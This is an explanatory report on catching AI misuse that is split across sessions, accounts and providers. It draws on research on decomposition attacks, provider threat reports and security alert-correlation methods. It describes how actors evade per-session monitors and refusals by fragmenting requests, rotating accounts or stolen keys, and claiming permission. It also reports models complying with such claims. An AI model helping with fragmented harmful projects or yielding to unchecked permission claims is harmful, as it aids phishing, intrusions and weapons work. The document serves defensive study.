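# Linking sessions and accounts to detect slow, distributed misuse of AI

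## How one harmful project becomes many harmless-looking requests

Distributed misuse means getting an AI system's help with a harmful project in pieces, over several conversations, accounts or weeks, so that no single request looks wrong. This is hard for providers, the companies that run AI systems, to catch because most of their safeguards work on one conversation at a time. A provider trains its model to refuse openly harmful requests and usually adds a monitor, a second program that reads the conversation and flags or blocks whatever looks dangerous. Both work best when the user's full purpose is clear from the conversation. Someone who asks only for the parts and assembles them elsewhere may never state that purpose. Security teams have faced a similar problem for decades with intruders who work slowly and leave faint traces in many different logs.

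*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described "mosaic prompts", in which a user combines permissible answers from separate conversations into an impermissible whole. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured the combined harm of many answers and proved that any defence that limits it also reduces usefulness. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that the pieces can come from different models, each safe by itself.

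### A phishing project in five sessions

Suppose someone plans to get the passwords of a company's employees by phishing, with a fake email that leads people to a fake login page. They need the page, the email and somewhere to host the page, and they ask an AI system for these in five sessions. A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task with tools such as a browser), and the model carries nothing over from one session to the next. The person also uses three accounts, each of which is one registered identity with the provider. The two sessions about the page run on the first account, the two about the email on the second and the one about hosting on the third.

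Several people may share an account, a thief may use a stolen one, and one person may hold a dozen, so this report uses "actor" for the person or group behind one or more accounts. Everything the actor does towards the phishing is a "campaign". Each of the five requests is a "fragment", meaning that it serves a harmful project but looks ordinary alone. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026), who also use phishing as a test case, attribute the difficulty to the model starting afresh each time while the person keeps every answer.

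### Why a single session cannot settle the matter

A per-session monitor judges one session without any information from others. Give it the request for a login page. Web developers ask for login pages all day long, and the phisher can ask in the same words. The argument that follows has three premises:

1. Some harmful projects break up into requests that honest users also make.
2. A per-session monitor has only the content of the session in front of it.
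3. Given the same content, a monitor returns the same verdict (or, if it has a random element, the same odds of each verdict).

The monitor must therefore treat the phisher and the developer alike. A better classifier doesn't help, because nothing in the session distinguishes them. They differ in how the answer is used next, which happens in other sessions or outside the provider's systems.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, turned this into a theorem about how many honest requests a defender must block to stop a harmful project. They assume that every fragment of the project also has honest requests for the same thing, which the defender cannot tell apart from the actor's. Blocking one indispensable part is enough to stop the project, so the defender should choose the part with the fewest honest requests. Let D be the number of honest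 requests for that part, and B the average number of honest requests the defender is prepared to block per campaign. For a single project and a single attempt at each part, the defender can reduce the actor's success rate to 1 − B/D at best, or to zero once B reaches D. Suppose, as an invented example, that each phishing campaign comes with 200 honest requests for login pages, 500 for emails and 40 for hosting. D is then 40, and to halve the phisher's chances the defender must block an average of 20 honest hosting requests per campaign.

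The researchers then tested detectors on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked outright, together with 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of functionality. Five of the eight scoring methods recognised those pieces in ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) But all eight methods scored only 0.49 to 0.54 at telling the attacker's requests from the honest ones, once the researchers had deleted a stock phrase that gave the honest ones away. The honest requests were synthetic and made to match the attacker's, so the result shows what happens when the first premise holds, but not how often it holds in real traffic.

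One more result from the same work shows where the missing information is. When all honest requests for a function came through one stable, recognisable group of users, and the attacker came as a stranger, an ideal defender could stop every attack at the cost of refusing about 0.8% of the honest look-alikes. When the honest users came as strangers too, the same protection cost 17.5%. The requests were identical in both cases and only the grouping differed. (The figures are for an actor who tries each request once, and the advantage shrinks against a persistent one.)

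### Where the argument gives way

Not every harmful project can be split into harmless-looking requests. Sun and colleagues tried to split and reassemble 491 tasks and succeeded with only 262, because in the others the pieces or the assembly didn't work. They used a single fixed model to do the splitting and gave it one try at each plan, so a better planner would presumably succeed with more. Glukhov and colleagues conceded in 2023 that the user must know how the parts fit together, and a person who knows that much may need less help.

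Fragments can also be suspicious on their own. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and had a weak model break them into sub-questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48% of the sub-questions. This is a huge gain for the attacker, but about half of the fragments still got no answer. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, did little better than chance at spotting the fragments (AUC 0.60). After training on fragments of exactly this kind it reached 0.76, so their wording evidently still reveals some of the purpose.

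A long campaign gives a monitor many chances to catch it, so a monitor can catch a fair share of campaigns in practice even if it cannot in principle settle whether a given request is part of a harmful project. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack that spreads a hacking task over separate agent sessions. In a first test, a standard monitor caught it only a fifth as often as earlier attacks. In a larger simulation, they counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. The same kind of monitor caught 75% of campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. It caught 55% when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by a hundred to one and the limit on wrong refusals was 1.5%.

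Some harmful projects require one dangerous step. If hardly any honest person asks for that step, D is close to zero and blocking it affects almost no honest users. This is a good reason to keep per-session monitors, and it fits the more general point in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. But blocking the step works only if it is hard as well as dangerous. If it is easy, the actor can take it to a model that doesn't refuse and use the guarded model only for the innocent part. Jones and colleagues had a strong, well-guarded model (Claude 3 Opus) write sound programs and a weak one (Llama 2 70B) put a security flaw into them. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone got above about 3%.

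So the argument holds only for projects made up of ordinary parts, or of ordinary parts plus something the actor can do elsewhere. The phishing project is one of these.

### Four situations that look alike

"Distributed" can mean several things, and the defender's view is very different in each.

A harmful project is easiest to monitor when all its requests come in one session. If the phisher had asked for the page, the email and the hosting in a single conversation, a monitor could have read all the requests in order. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, many of which split a harmful task into three to thirteen steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well (AUC 0.95), but they were poor at raising the alarm after the agent had first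 committed to something harmful and before it had finished. Long sessions are also harder to monitor. The harmless sessions in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) run to as many as 1.02 million tokens (words or parts of words), which creates many chances for a false alert, and classifiers that judge whole sessions have to read the longest ones in parts.

When a project is spread over many sessions on one account, the provider can connect the pieces if it has kept the sessions and looks at them together. Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when it uncovered a hacking operation by combining evidence from separate agent sessions, according to the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues. Isak and Dressman measured how much splitting work across sessions helps an attacker. They gave nine models the same sub-tasks in one prompt, then over several turns of one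 conversation, then in separate sessions, and counted a success when the attacker ended up with at least half of the harmful result. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% over several turns, and 37.4% in separate sessions. It hardly changed for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The phishing example belongs to the next case, many accounts at one provider. The provider has every fragment in its own logs but doesn't know that the three accounts belong together. Sun and colleagues distinguish between the requests that a service can link and the people who actually pool the answers. These groupings can differ, since one actor may appear as several unrelated customers, and an office full of unrelated people may look like one customer. They describe two worlds with identical records, where the accounts share their answers in only one. The provider can't tell from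 the requests alone which world it is in, so it needs outside evidence, such as a payment method or a verified identity. Brown and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that using many accounts is also harder for the actor, because each new account takes effort and perhaps a new payment method, and switching between accounts may itself look odd.

The last and worst case for the defender is an actor who uses several providers. If a phisher gets the page from one company, the email from another and the hosting advice from a third, each company's logs hold only one kind of fragment. Companies could share information, but none of them would have logs from a model that the actor runs on their own computer.

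### Counting hits and misses

Three numbers describe how well a monitor does. Take 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are harmful, and an imaginary monitor with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful accounts | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 144 | 9,856 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 45 of 100, or 45%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 45 of 144, or about 31%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%.

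A monitor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The per-session detector that Isak and Dressman used for comparison had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%, so its alarms were nearly always right, but it missed more than half of the attacks. Their test set was balanced between harmful and harmless cases, and precision drops when harmful cases are rare, as they are in real traffic. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall and so changes with the mix of cases in the test. They instead report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%.

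A monitor's measured performance also depends on whether results are counted by session, campaign or user. If a monitor flags one of the phisher's five sessions, its recall is 20% by session and 100% by campaign. At a false positive rate of 1% per session, an honest user who opens a hundred sessions has about a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent.

### What a detector has to decide

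A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier sessions or other accounts and uses it in later judgements. Before it can do anything about the phisher, it has to pick out the five related sessions from among millions and link them, using evidence such as a shared payment card, a resemblance between the page and the email, or a pattern of working hours. If it links too few sessions, it will miss the full campaign, but if it links too many, it may mistake unrelated people's requests for a coordinated crime.

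Someone launching an honest website might also ask for a login page, an email and hosting advice, so it is unclear how much evidence is enough to infer misuse. The fourth and fifth sessions might provide that evidence, or might only show that the website is taking longer than planned.

The provider can then refuse the next request, close the accounts, pass the file to a human analyst or keep watching. Raising an alarm at the first request for a login page would disrupt many developers, but waiting until the email has been sent would be too late to help employees who have already entered their passwords.

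## Documented cases of misuse spread over sessions and accounts

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish threat reports describing people who misused AI and how the companies responded. Several of these people spread their work over many sessions or accounts. Where the companies disclose how an investigation began, it was usually with a single suspicious request or account, or a tip from outside, and investigators then looked for related activity. They seldom discovered a plan by piecing together activity that had looked innocent.

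### An espionage campaign run through coding agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for an actor it has seen misusing AI). The operators, who Anthropic suspects worked for a state, used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company.

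An intrusion consists of many small technical jobs, many of which a tester hired by the system's owner would also do. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 operation mentioned earlier by combining sessions, so linking was part of the detection as well as the clean-up. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders have to take this largely on trust. AI CERTs notes that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

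Others have since adopted the method. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes state services, criminals and lone individuals running attacks through agents. One group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Claude started afresh in each session, but the group saved their target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that a new session could pick up where the last one had stopped.

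### One person behind many accounts

One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A script prompted Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. If the person used the accounts evenly, each produced only three or four batches, which a limit on per-account output would hardly catch.

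Each of these batches asked for invented news, though, so a per-session monitor could have flagged any of them on its own. The 29 accounts mainly protected the person against limits and bans. Anthropic says only that it found the operation in an internal investigation. The indicators it shared with other platforms include the scripts and the fixed format of the output, and either would help link the accounts. By then matching videos had appeared on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but Anthropic found no sign that they had reached a wider audience.

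The case of GTG-30006, an Iranian actor, is much closer to the phishing example. The actor used free accounts in 16 "organisations", recorded as separate customers with one user each, to build spyware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. It built and tested these tools with Claude but did not use Claude to run live attacks. The actor broke the projects into web-development requests that were each benign. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards were less consistent when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. This fits the laboratory result of Brown and colleagues, whose test model answered far more sub-questions than whole questions. However, Anthropic gives no success rate for the split requests and doesn't explain how it established that the 16 organisations belonged together.

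The clearest example of misuse through harmless-looking requests is a consumer fraud. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, and the studio told customers that the service was fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says that no single exchange showed that customers were being deceived or charged. Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which resell access to AI models and also supply companies that want to copy Claude. Anthropic says that it often catches such accounts with its general checks for account abuse. Those checks can work even when the conversations show no signs of misuse.

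### Accounts with nothing obvious in common

In another influence operation, several people used Claude to impersonate a real activist. They had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style, then hold live conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic can tell, the contacts did not know about the impersonation. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran.

The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no signs of coordination. But their operators all used the same AI agent platform, followed the same playbook, and repeatedly referred to the leadership of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. At least four operators worked for media outlets of the group's political front. This evidence was enough to link the accounts but not to establish who was in charge. Anthropic thinks someone probably directed the work centrally, but could not verify to what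 extent.

Similar working methods are weaker evidence than a shared payment card, because people copy one another's methods. Here the case rested on the combination.

### A weapons project split over sessions

A group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes used Claude Code in place of software engineers. The group ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests.

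Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

A provider that discards requests after refusing them loses a lead, because the people who sent them may have dozens of other sessions in which nothing looked wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether it found this group through the requests it blocked.

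### When an account and an actor don't match

After linking accounts correctly, investigators still have to determine what each one was used for. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building a swarm of autonomous attack drones, but eight held only ordinary freelance work. Averaging over all nine would make the team look mostly harmless, but it would also be wrong to treat the eight ordinary accounts as evidence of weapons work just because they were linked.

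Many people can also share one account. Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies that an already banned "account farm" had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The link to the account farm was correct, but anyone who read the account's history as one person's project would have mistakenly combined the plans of unrelated customers.

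Stolen access is even harder to handle for a monitor that adds up evidence by account, because the owner's honest work dilutes the evidence and the owner may get the blame. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials with which a customer's software calls the model. The hacktivist rotated among the keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the rightful owners' traffic, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. SecurityBrief US reported a related case from Google, in which an intruder broke into a victim's cloud environment and switched on AI services there.

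### Clues from outside the provider's logs

Anthropic found two of the nine influence operations in the September report after outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Presumably Anthropic's own monitoring had not yet flagged either operation.

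OpenAI has found the same spread across companies in its own cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), a notice from February, reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The accompanying report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes case studies ranging from romance scams to a Chinese influence operation whose operator used more than one model. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described the return of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other video models.

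*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes an attacker's exposed server that analysts found. Cooperating agents on the server turned newly published security patches into working attacks and launched them without a human. The server also held data stolen from victims and a configuration file that labelled the model keys as being for "auto-exploitation". The agents could call several companies' models as well as models running locally, so any one provider would have had at most part of the traffic, while the server held the whole set-up.

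In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about risky research on the chikungunya virus. The content and the military institute involved worried the company enough to investigate. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. The platform used a service under which no one retains the content of requests, so there was less history to link. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. A provider may therefore have to link the same campaign again after most of the old identifiers are gone.

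| Campaign | Spread over | How it came to light | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage (GTG-1002) | Separate agent sessions | Combined evidence from sessions | A few of about 30 targets breached |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 29 accounts, one person | Internal investigation | Videos on three platforms |
| Iranian spyware | 16 one-person organisations | No public explanation | Tools built and tested |
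| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Accounts with no shared infrastructure | Internal investigation | Live conversations with his contacts |
| Yemeni rocket and missiles | Many sessions, several agents | Internal investigation | One test firing, apparently failed |
| Covert platform for virus researchers | Resellers and fake accounts | One blocked request | In regular use; back within days of the ban |
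| Automated exploits (Google) | Several companies' models | Exposed server | Data stolen from victims |

### Logs from the criminals' own machines

All the cases from Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a provider noticing something or getting a tip. Cisco Talos, the security-research group of the network company Cisco, instead used prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online, as Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported in August. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save these logs on the user's computer. One machine can hold logs from several tools, and no single provider has all of them.

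Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way past the models' safeguards. But many of the actors simply said that they owned the equipment or had permission, and the model usually complied. One person switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. Another was building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and the model put up serious resistance only after it had delivered the basic version. Better linking would have done little about an unchecked claim of permission in a single session, so a lack of linking does not explain most of the failures in these logs.

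The logs also include 64 sessions that Talos recovered from a Portuguese-speaking operator who was probing Brazilian shopping and health-care websites, among others. Some of the material looked like a real consultant's work, including test spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company. But the operator also had a demonstration turned into a working password-guesser, which tried around 1.9 million candidates without success. Even with the sessions side by side, Talos could not determine whether the work was authorised.

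The people in Talos's sample were careless enough to leave their logs exposed, so it probably underrepresents those who carefully divide a project among a dozen accounts. It also leans towards tools that store prompts on the user's machine, so it may not represent people who use a chat website.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 a US soldier died in a truck that exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police later said that the soldier had used ChatGPT while preparing, asking about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

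Each of these questions has an ordinary explanation. Sport shooters buy exploding targets and care about the speed of ammunition, and plenty of people wonder about fireworks before a holiday. If the questions all came from one account, linking them would have been easy, but the combined list still fits a hobbyist rather well. If 10,000 people asked about all three subjects in a year and one of them was planning an attack (both figures are invented), an alarm triggered by the combination would be wrong 9,999 times.

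The questions look like preparation now that we know what he did next. A monitor would have had to judge them before the explosion, and it is unclear whether even the full set justified more than a closer review. The phishing example is easier for a defender to judge, because few honest projects include both a login page that imitates a particular company and an email in that company's name.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

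Providers publish case studies of campaigns they caught, so a campaign that linking failed to expose and nobody else reported would not appear. The published cases are good evidence that investigators can link accounts and sessions, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how often investigators fail to do so.

Companies also choose which of the cases they detect to write about. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. A larger collection reduces this selection but still includes only misuse that was detected. For instance, Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found all 832 of the accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and later mapped to stages of attacks.

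Google can draw on more kinds of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) used Gemini data, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. Mandiant's work can reveal attackers whom no AI company had noticed. This evidence is also selective, because a victim must first discover the break-in and call for help.

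No public study appears to measure how common distributed misuse is. Outsiders can't measure it because they don't have the conversations, or the payment, device and network records that might show which accounts are linked. They also usually don't know how many accounts a provider examined to find its published cases. Even with full access, they would need to know which harmless-looking sessions were harmful, and the evidence for that may be on someone's laptop or with another provider.

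The provider is better placed to count cases, but it can only count those it recognises. Anthropic ran one limited count, covering 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm as well as good. This was possible because it had already narrowed the search to a small group. To produce a count for all users, it would have to examine a random sample closely. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a harmful campaign, a sample of 10,000 accounts would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. If it did contain one, and the campaign used several accounts, the sample would probably miss the others, and the sessions of the one it contained might look innocent.

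An easier check would use campaigns discovered by others. Talos's logs record what known bad actors typed, so a provider could look up how many of those sessions its monitors had flagged at the time. The result would estimate the monitors' recall, at least for criminals who leave their logs exposed.

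## How security teams correlate alerts

An alert is a record that a detector found an event suspicious. Alert correlation means grouping alerts that probably stem from one cause, so that someone can judge them together. Security teams need it because they run many detectors at once, for example on network traffic, server activity and website logs, and a single break-in may set off all of these several times. Teams usually group alerts in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects an organisation's security logs, converts them to a common format and runs correlation rules over them. Two analysts at the research firm Gartner coined the term SIEM in 2005, but the methods are older.

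### From seven alerts to one

In *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*, Valeur, Vigna and colleagues (2004) built the whole process of correlating alerts as a chain of ten steps. Their running example is an invented attack that lasts about fifteen seconds. An attacker scans a server, breaks in through its web software, and then needs two tries to take full control. Four detectors raise seven alerts, one of which comes from an unrelated worm (a program that spreads by itself) that attacks the same server during the scan and fails.

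The system first makes the alerts comparable. Two detectors reported the scan under different names, so the system gives both alerts the same name and puts all alerts into one format. It then fills in missing fields, such as the start time or the target. This removes no alerts, but the later steps depend on it. In one set of test data, the system found six multi-step attacks when it filled in the missing fields and none when it didn't.

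Next, the system merges two alerts as duplicates if they come from different detectors, occur within two seconds of each other and match in every field they share except the exact time. The two scan alerts become one "meta-alert", a summary that keeps references to the alerts it combines so that an analyst can check them.

The system then verifies each alert by testing whether the attack could have worked. The worm used a flaw in Microsoft's web server and the machine runs Linux, so the system marks that alert as irrelevant. Verification comes before most of the grouping because, if failed attacks go into the groups, the correlator can easily piece together a whole intrusion that never happened.

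The grouping itself takes several steps:

- One step joins alerts with the same source and the same target within 120 seconds, such as the two attempts to take control.
- Another connects what a network detector saw to what happened inside the machine, by looking up which program was listening on the port under attack. (A port is a numbered entrance for one kind of traffic.)
- A further step collects the alerts in which one source attacks many machines, or many sources attack one.
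- The last compares the groups with patterns that an expert has written down, such as a scan, then a break-in, then a seizure of control. It gives up on a pattern after 20 minutes without a related alert.

Other systems join alerts when one attack creates the conditions for the next, which is closer to rebuilding a plan.

Finally, the system ranks the remaining alerts. It checks which other services depend on the one under attack and looks up each service's importance in a database that the administrator fills in by hand. The analyst gets one high-priority report covering the scan, the break-in and the takeover.

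### How much each step removed

The researchers ran the chain on seven data sets, which ranged from about 37,000 alerts in three hours to 6.4 million in two days, according to course notes on *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation*. The same step could remove nearly everything in one data set and nothing in another:

| Step | Data | Alerts removed or set aside | Reason |
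|---|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | Defcon hacking contest | 28% | Two detectors saw most of the traffic |
| Merging duplicates | US Air Force laboratory | None | Only one detector |
| Verification | Two bait machines on the internet | 97.3% (Linux), 96.5% (Windows) | Most attacks could not work on these machines |
| Joining by source and target | Student hacking contest | 99% | Password guessing set off floods of alerts |

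Even large reductions can leave many alerts to review. The two bait machines, which nobody was using, drew 260,120 alerts in ten days. About 7,600 remained after verification, or some 760 a day. Grouping would reduce that number further.

The search for multi-step attacks removed few alerts in any dataset, but its purpose is to explain alerts. It found no multi-step attacks in the Air Force data, which probably contained many, because the scan alerts lacked the addresses of the scanned machines, apparently because of an export error.

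These percentages measure the reduction in what the analyst has to read, not accuracy. A program that discarded 99% of alerts at random would also score 99%. None of the data sets had ground truth good enough to check each step, so Valeur and colleagues reviewed the output by hand and found it consistent with the written descriptions of the attacks, where these existed.

Correlation can discard useful alerts when reduction becomes the goal. *Reducing the Correlation Processing Time by Using a Novel Intrusion Alert Correlation Model* (Elshoush, 2014) describes a later variant that reorders the chain to discard alerts as early as possible. It also adds a step that deletes every alert the system has failed to group with another, because false alerts tend to be random and so rarely match anything. On four sets of alerts from staged attacks, this step deleted between 40% and 81% of the remaining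 alerts. In one set, the whole chain reduced 891 alerts to 6. This would be a terrible rule for detecting distributed misuse, since an alert about one fragment of the misuse may match nothing until the system links it to related activity in other accounts.

### Correlation by similarity

Joining alerts only when the source is identical fails as soon as the attacker moves to the address next door. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, therefore let alerts match imperfectly. For each field that two alerts share, their system computes a similarity *s* between 0 (no match) and 1 (perfect match). The overall similarity is a weighted average:

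similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weight *w* expresses how strongly we expect that field to match if the two alerts are related, and it changes with the situation. Someone scanning a network moves from machine to machine, so the target gets a low weight. In some flooding attacks, the sender forges the source address, so the source gets a low weight.

Some fields also have a minimum similarity, and if any of them falls below it, the overall similarity is zero. The system adds each new alert to the most similar existing group if the overall similarity passes a threshold. Otherwise, the alert starts a new group.

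In an invented example, someone probes three ports on a mail server on Monday, which triggers alert A. On Wednesday, a probe of the same three ports on a different server, from a neighbouring address, triggers alert B. Alert C comes ten minutes after A and concerns the same ports on the same mail server, but the source address belongs to an unrelated network. The threshold is 0.65, and the source address must match at 0.5 or higher.

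| Field | Weight | B compared with A | C compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ports | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind of attack | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Target machine | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Time | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 2.04 / 2.5 = 0.82 | 1.7 / 2.5 = 0.68 |

B joins A despite the different machine and the two-day gap. C's average would also pass, but C stays out because its source address fails the minimum. Excluding C is correct if it comes from a stranger who happened to scan for the same weaknesses, but not if the same attacker has rented a second connection. Dropping the minimum would catch that attacker but also let in strangers. No choice of weights solves this, because the alerts don't show which of the two is behind C.

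Valdes and Skinner used their judgement to fill in a table of similarities between kinds of attack. A probe followed by a privilege violation (someone exceeding their access rights) scores 0.6, while the reverse order scores 0.2, because people usually scan first and break in afterwards. The minimum similarity required for each feature also determines what the system groups together. If it requires a close match on the detector, the source and the target, it groups repeated reports of one event. If it no longer requires the same detector, it merges different detectors' reports of one incident, and if it also stops requiring the same kind of attack, it can join the stages of an intrusion.

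In three weeks of live traffic, the method reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups, a cut of 86%. The paper's summary gives a cut of half to two-thirds for live use and doesn't explain the difference. One group was a slow scan in which somebody at two neighbouring addresses tried the same few ports on eleven machines over nearly six days, in ten small steps that each looked trivial. This is the most important result for slow misuse, because the correlator could link steps that were far apart in time, as long as the ports and the address neighbourhood stayed the same.

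The system averages over only the fields that both alerts contain, so two alerts with just two fields in common get a perfect score if both fields match. This weakness matters more outside computer networks. A sensible system would also record how many fields it compared.

### Fixed rules and running scores

Many SIEM rules are much simpler than this. A typical one raises an alarm after three failed logins from one machine within a minute. Anyone can understand such a rule and see why it fired, and it stops crude password guessing. But an intruder who tries one password every 31 seconds never triggers it and can make nearly 2,800 guesses a day. Stretching the window to a day would catch this intruder, but it would also flag everyone who mistypes a password three times in a day.

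In risk scoring, each suspicious event adds points to the user or machine involved, and an alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. The events can be of different kinds and don't have to match a predefined pattern, so a login at a strange hour, a new device and a large download can together trigger an alarm even if none of them would trigger one alone. The points usually expire after a while, because otherwise every busy employee would eventually reach the threshold.

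Suppose an AI provider scored the five phishing sessions from the first section this way, with an alarm at 100 points. Each session about the login page gets 20 points, each session about the email gets 25, and the one about hosting gets 15. The total of 105 would trigger the alarm, but the phisher used three accounts, which score only 40, 50 and 15 points. Risk scoring therefore depends on adding up points for the right entity, which is often not the account. False alarms are just as easy to cause, because a web agency that builds six login pages in a week would score 120 points for honest work.

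### When the logs are conversations

An AI provider could run much the same chain. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| In a computer network | At an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Alert | A monitor's flag or score for a session, or a warning from a check on sign-ups or payments |
| Source address | Account, device, payment card or network address |
| Target machine | The company, person or system that the request concerns, if the user mentions one |
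| Kind of attack | The kind of work, such as writing a login page |
| Test whether the attack could work | Check whether the model helped, and whether the result was usable |

Several steps carry over well. Merging alerts would save reviewers a lot of reading, because two monitors may flag the same session and a user may rephrase a refused request ten times. Meta-alerts are useful too, because a reviewer who can open the underlying sessions may notice that the system has wrongly linked different people, such as customers of a reseller. Part of the verification is easier than in a network, since the provider knows whether its model refused. Network defenders set aside attacks that cannot work as mostly noise, but an AI provider should keep refused requests because they can be leads.

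Other steps are harder because prompts are free text. Port 80 appears as the same number in every log, but people can ask for a login page in many ways. Before a correlator can compare two requests field by field, a program has to read them and record what the user wants built, for whom, and whether it imitates a real company. That program will make mistakes, and the Air Force data showed that one missing field can cause problems in later steps.

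Text can also change form between sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a secret that enters an AI system as an entry in a settings file, appears in a later session as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and leaves in a third session as an attachment to a status update. Nothing in the attachment marks it as secret, so a correlator that matches fields cannot connect it to the original entry.

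An AI provider also cannot see the parts of an attack that happen outside its service. Valeur and colleagues could test the machines under attack because they had access to them. A provider can often tell whether the code for a login page runs, but not whether the phisher put the page online or whether an employee typed in a password. The targeted company's security team also sees only part of the attack, but that part includes the harm.

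Intrusion detectors also have an advantage that doesn't carry over to detecting AI misuse. Many look for known attack techniques, such as sending a web server the exact data that makes it crash, which few honest people do. Asking an AI model for a login page doesn't reveal bad intent in the same way. Grouping requests helps if the combination is rarer among honest users than the individual requests are, but a correlator can't change how rare it is.

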